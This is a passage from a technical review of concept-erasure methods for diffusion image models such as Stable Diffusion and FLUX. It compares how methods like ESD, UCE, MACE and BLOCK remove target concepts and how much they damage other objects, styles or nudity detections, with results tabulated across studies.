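| Method and placement | Zhang and colleagues: objects | Zhang and colleagues: styles | Gandikota and colleagues: objects | Gandikota and colleagues: nudity | Wei and colleagues: similar objects | Wei and colleagues: similar styles | Kumar and colleagues: objects in FLUX |
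|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, layers unclear | 7.2 / 19.5 | 21.0 / 8.8 | – | – | 10.3 / 19.9 | 1.7 / 48.7 | – |
| ESD-x, cross-attention | – | – | – | 0.18 | – | – | – |
| ESD-u, all other layers | – | – | 12.6 / 15.0 | 0.23 | – | – | – |
| ConceptPrune, feed-forward layers | 5.7 / 32.5 | 19.2 / 16.7 | – | – | – | – | – |
| AGE, denoising network | 9.6 / 5.6 | 17.2 / 6.7 | – | – | – | – | – |
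| UCE, keys and values in Stable Diffusion | 7.8 / 6.7 | 14.5 / 1.1 | 2.6 / −1.6 | 0.12 | 17.4 / 8.5 | 4.7 / 38.5 | 12.6 / 13.0 |
| Double projections, keys and values | 0.8 / 2.4 | 11.7 / 0.5 | – | – | – | – | – |
| MACE, keys and values | – | – | – | – | 1.4 / 15.1 | 3.6 / 10.6 | – |
| LocoEdit, selected layers | – | – | – | – | – | – | 64.3 / 4.1 |
| BLOCK, between text and image networks | – | – | – | – | – | – | 6.8 / −1.3 |

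Even the placements are partly uncertain. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which version of ESD they used. Wei and colleagues list either 44 million or 816 million trained parameters for ESD, which suggests that they used both versions. Gandikota and colleagues describe ESD-u in one passage as training only cross-attention and in another as training everything except cross-attention. The second description matches the original definition.

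### Why UCE's results differ so much

UCE's loss in Stable Diffusion ranges from −1.6 to 38.5 points across tests, although it edits the same matrices each time. Two of the tests used the same ten ImageNet classes, but recognition of the nine classes left unsuppressed rose slightly in Gandikota and colleagues' earlier test and fell by 6.7 points in Zhang and colleagues' later one.

UCE left 56% of golf balls recognisable in Zhang and colleagues' test but 0.8% in an earlier one, although both papers describe it as editing only the last token of a name. The choice of replacement probably explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues gave each class a fixed replacement suggested by ChatGPT, such as "sphere" for the golf ball and "box" for the cassette player. The earlier test may have used a replacement less suggestive of a golf ball than "sphere". The choice of replacement can also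 change how much the edit damages other concepts.

The tests also differed in scoring, so the later one could detect damage that the earlier one would largely have missed. In the earlier test, recognition of cassette players started at only 15.6%, so losing it entirely would have lowered the nine-class average by just 1.7 points. In the later test, which used merged labels, the same loss would have lowered the average by 8.7 points.

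But scoring can't explain UCE's largest loss, 20.8 points, because that loss came from removing the cassette player itself. In the earlier test, the same removal raised recognition of the other classes by 5.2 points.

The preservation lists make the results more puzzling. Gandikota and colleagues used no list in this test, while Zhang and colleagues listed other classes, which should have reduced the loss. A list can instead increase the loss by making the weight change larger, but neither group tested whether this happened.

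None of the ten classes is a close relative of another, so both tests mainly measure damage to distant concepts.

### Comparing methods at equal removal

A method that barely changes the target will usually have little effect on other concepts too. Concept Ablation trains the model to treat the target like a replacement concept. In the test by Wei and colleagues, it lowered the score for similar objects by only 0.3 points, but it also left 83.5% of target objects recognisable, so the small drop reflects weak removal rather than good locality.

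ESD-u shows a similar trade-off across targets between removing the target and preserving other classes. Gandikota and colleagues found that it often removed a church's crosses and tinted windows but left the building. The classifier recognised a church in 54.2% of images, and recognition of the other classes fell by 7.1 points, the smallest loss of the ten removals. ESD-u removed the French horn most thoroughly. The classifier recognised it in only 0.4% of images, but recognition of the other classes fell by 26.4 points, the largest loss. The remaining eight removals follow this pattern only loosely.

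In the test by Zhang and colleagues, all five methods reduced recognition of the chain saw and the French horn to 1% or less. Averaged over those two removals, recognition of the other classes fell by 34.4 points with ConceptPrune, 21.4 with ESD and 7.3 with AGE, but only two to three with the closed-form edits, UCE and double projections. The order was the same in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where all five methods reduced recognition of three targets to 3% or less. There, the other classes lost 30.3 points with ConceptPrune, 26.4 with ESD, 2.7 with AGE, 2.0 with UCE and 0.8 with double projections. Weak removal therefore doesn't explain why the closed-form edits affected other classes so little.

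These results favour changing the key and value matrices, but AGE complicates that conclusion. AGE trains the denoising network, as ESD does, yet it did almost as little damage as UCE in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Unlike ESD, it has a preservation term and uses a search to choose a replacement concept close to the target. These features could explain most of its advantage over ESD, although the two methods may also have trained different layers.

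ConceptPrune did the most damage to other concepts, for both objects and styles. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pruning removes neurons that other concepts also depend on. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, make the same argument about neuron-level edits in general. That is reasonable, but ConceptPrune also switches neurons off instead of redirecting the target to a chosen replacement, so the damage may come from this method of editing rather than from editing the feed-forward layers.

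The strongest evidence against a simple ranking of placements comes from the artists' styles in the test by Wei and colleagues. UCE and MACE both change the key and value matrices, and they used nearly identical replacements, "art style" for UCE and "style" for MACE. UCE left 4.7% of the target styles recognisable and MACE left 3.6%. But styles similar to the targets lost 38.5 points with UCE and 10.6 with MACE, and random styles lost 27.8 and 5.1. The most likely causes of this difference are how MACE trains and merges its adapters and the general captions it preserves by default.

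These losses for UCE are far larger than the 1.1 points that Zhang and colleagues measured for styles. Wei and colleagues used a classifier trained on 129 styles, which recognised similar styles in 68.7% of the unedited model's images. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP with a short list of labels for each artist, and their figure before editing was 90.3%. A small change in brushwork is more likely to cause a misclassification when there are 129 classes.

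For objects, MACE removed more than ESD and did less damage. UCE damaged similar objects least, but it left 17.4% of the targets, compared with 1.4% for MACE. When prompts described an object without naming it, however, UCE suppressed the target slightly more often than MACE. UCE replaced "cat" with "animal", while MACE replaced every object with "sky", which probably required a larger change.

The comparison between MACE and ESD is fairer on unsafe themes, because both still produced unsafe images in about a fifth of cases. Scores for harmless subjects that resembled the unsafe ones fell by 6.1 points with MACE and 15.1 with ESD.

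A method can also damage other concepts when it fails to remove its target. Forget-Me-Not, which trains a model to attend less to the target's name, left target objects as recognisable as before in Stable Diffusion 2.1, yet recognition fell by 12.5 points for similar objects and 17.9 for random ones. Wei and colleagues describe this method as fine-tuning cross-attention, but they list 866 million trained parameters, which would be roughly the whole denoising network.

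### Why ESD also harms distant classes

ESD's average loss of 19.5 points on distant classes seems to conflict with the finding by Bui and colleagues that strong damage stays near the target. Different scoring explains part of this. Zhang and colleagues counted only the classifier's top prediction, while Bui and colleagues mostly counted the top five, so a drop from first to third place for "parachute" would lower the first score but not the second.

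Scoring is only part of the explanation. When Bui and colleagues used ESD to remove five ImageNet classes at once, five other classes lost more than 40 points even by the more lenient count. ESD can therefore cause damage broadly as well as near the target, which is plausible because its loss protects no other concept.

Broad damage varies widely. Zhang and colleagues report that removing the English springer with ESD lowered the other classes' scores by 20.7 points in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 43.9 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The removal was more thorough in 1.5, leaving 1.0% of springers instead of 4.7%, but that difference is small compared with the extra damage. Repeated runs on each model varied by only a few points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

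Lu and colleagues found less damage with both versions of ESD. They tested nearly the same objects, plus three artists' styles. Unrelated concepts remained recognisable in 70% to 71% of images, while the unedited model produced recognisable targets in 78%. If the unrelated concepts started at a similar level, they lost only seven or eight points. Differences in the strength and length of training may explain why the studies differ.

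Wei and colleagues found that removing a concept can damage both similar concepts and randomly chosen ones. After ESD removed an object, similar objects lost 19.9 points and random ones lost 6.6. With UCE, the losses were 8.5 and 1.0. Both methods did much more damage to similar objects, but ESD also harmed random objects more than UCE did. For styles, even randomly chosen artists lost 36.2 points with ESD, perhaps because any two painters' works have more in common than two unrelated objects do.

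### Moving one loss to another placement

The two versions of ESD apply the same loss to different layers, so comparing them is close to a controlled test of placement. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the choice of layers made little difference to unrelated concepts, although ESD-u removed slightly more of the targets.

Changing the method mattered far more. Lu and colleagues tested seven methods, and all of them left less than 5% of targets recognisable:

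| Method | Target recognised | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |

Task vectors, which first train the network to draw the target more often and then apply the opposite weight change, lowered scores on unrelated concepts by about ten points more than ESD did. This difference is much larger than the one between the two ESD placements.

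Gandikota and colleagues compared methods for removing nudity. UCE and ESD-x both edit cross-attention and reduced nudity by similar amounts, but UCE changed ordinary images less, with an LPIPS of 0.12 compared with 0.18. Because both methods edit the same part of the model, the difference must come from how each computes its edit. ESD-u, which applies the ESD loss to layers outside cross-attention, had a higher LPIPS of 0.23. But it also removed more nudity, cutting the number of nude images by 64% compared with 49% for UCE, so the increase in LPIPS can't be attributed to placement alone.

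Placement probably matters more when concepts look alike, as it did for painting styles in the original ESD experiments.

The AdvUnlearn experiments applied the ESD loss to either the denoising network or the text encoder. FID was much worse with the text encoder, but this gap disappeared once the loss also protected other prompts. This result doesn't show that the two placements are equally local, because FID on everyday captions is a poor measure of damage to concepts close to the suppressed one.

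An ungated low-rank adapter is equivalent to a fixed weight change, so the gate matters more than keeping the adapter as a separate module. But CPE, the gated adapter that outperformed UCE and MACE, also uses its own loss and a large set of preserved concepts, so its advantage doesn't come from the gate alone.

None of these studies applies the same loss to the text encoder, the cross-attention layers and an adapter while holding the replacement, the preserved concepts and the amount of removal constant. A direct test would tune each version until, say, 5% of springers remained recognisable, then compare the effects on Clumber spaniels.

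Xiahou and colleagues similarly distinguish where to edit from how to edit, and argue that recent methods concentrate on how. Their method trains a single cross-attention block, which it chooses by looking for internal features that respond to the target. In one example from SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, features for nudity were strongly active in only one of the four blocks examined. This suggests that removal may not require changes to every block. Averaged over four concepts, the method removed targets 36 percentage points more often than the best earlier method. But it also uses a new training signal, so the improvement can't be attributed to the choice of block alone.

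### Newer models

Results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not carry over to newer models, where text and image features mix differently. BLOCK, the method by Kumar and colleagues, edits a point between the usual placements. It replaces the layer that carries text into the image network with a small network that imitates it. For an input $x$, this network computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

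TopK keeps the 32 largest features in $z$ and sets the rest to zero. To remove a concept, BLOCK finds the features that the concept's name activates and rewrites the matching columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ so that together they produce the output for an empty prompt.

With BLOCK, spillover depends on shared features rather than on the angle between two embeddings. If a Clumber spaniel shares 20 of its 32 active features with a springer, removing the springer changes the contribution of those 20, while a church that shares none keeps exactly the same output. But BLOCK redirects every feature active for the target, including any that the target shares with many other concepts.

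In FLUX, BLOCK removed more target objects than UCE and preserved other objects better. The comparison is less clear in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where BLOCK left 32.0% of targets recognisable and lowered scores for other objects by 1.3 points, while UCE left 15.6% recognisable and lowered those scores by 12.1 points. BLOCK's smaller effect on other objects there may mean that it is more local, or only that it removes less.

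On Infinity-8B, which generates images piece by piece instead of by denoising, BLOCK and LocoEdit removed nearly the same share of target objects, leaving 9.8% and 11.3% respectively. Other objects remained recognisable in 95.7% of images with BLOCK but only 70.5% with LocoEdit.

Some of BLOCK's advantage may come from its training data. Kumar and colleagues trained the replacement layer on prompts about the same objects and styles they later tested. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, they also tried training it on only five of the ten styles. Removing one of those five left other styles recognisable in 69.6% of images, compared with 62.1% in the unedited model. Removing a style left out of training was less effective and left other styles recognisable in only 51.0% of images.

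The style results for FLUX are even harder to interpret, because the unedited model recognisably produced the requested style in only 31.8% of images. After editing, the figure was 32.6% with UCE and 33.6% with LocoEdit, so by this measure neither method removed the styles. Their high scores for preserving other styles therefore don't show that suppression stayed local.

Nudity removal in FLUX is a more useful comparison. The unedited model produced 605 detections of nudity on a standard set of prompts. UCE reduced this to 173, and EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method built for models like FLUX, reduced it to 199. Although these reductions were similar, UCE worsened FID from 21.32 to 30.71, while EraseAnything worsened it only to 21.75. BLOCK reduced detections to 153 with an FID of 22.78. In this test, closed-form edits therefore lose the advantage they have over fine-tuning in Stable Diffusion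 1.4.

Zhang and colleagues found small losses when they edited FLUX's embedding layers. They take this as a sign that edits deeper in a network, such as in its attention layers, are more likely to spread. But their comparison changed both the model and the placement, so either could explain the small losses.
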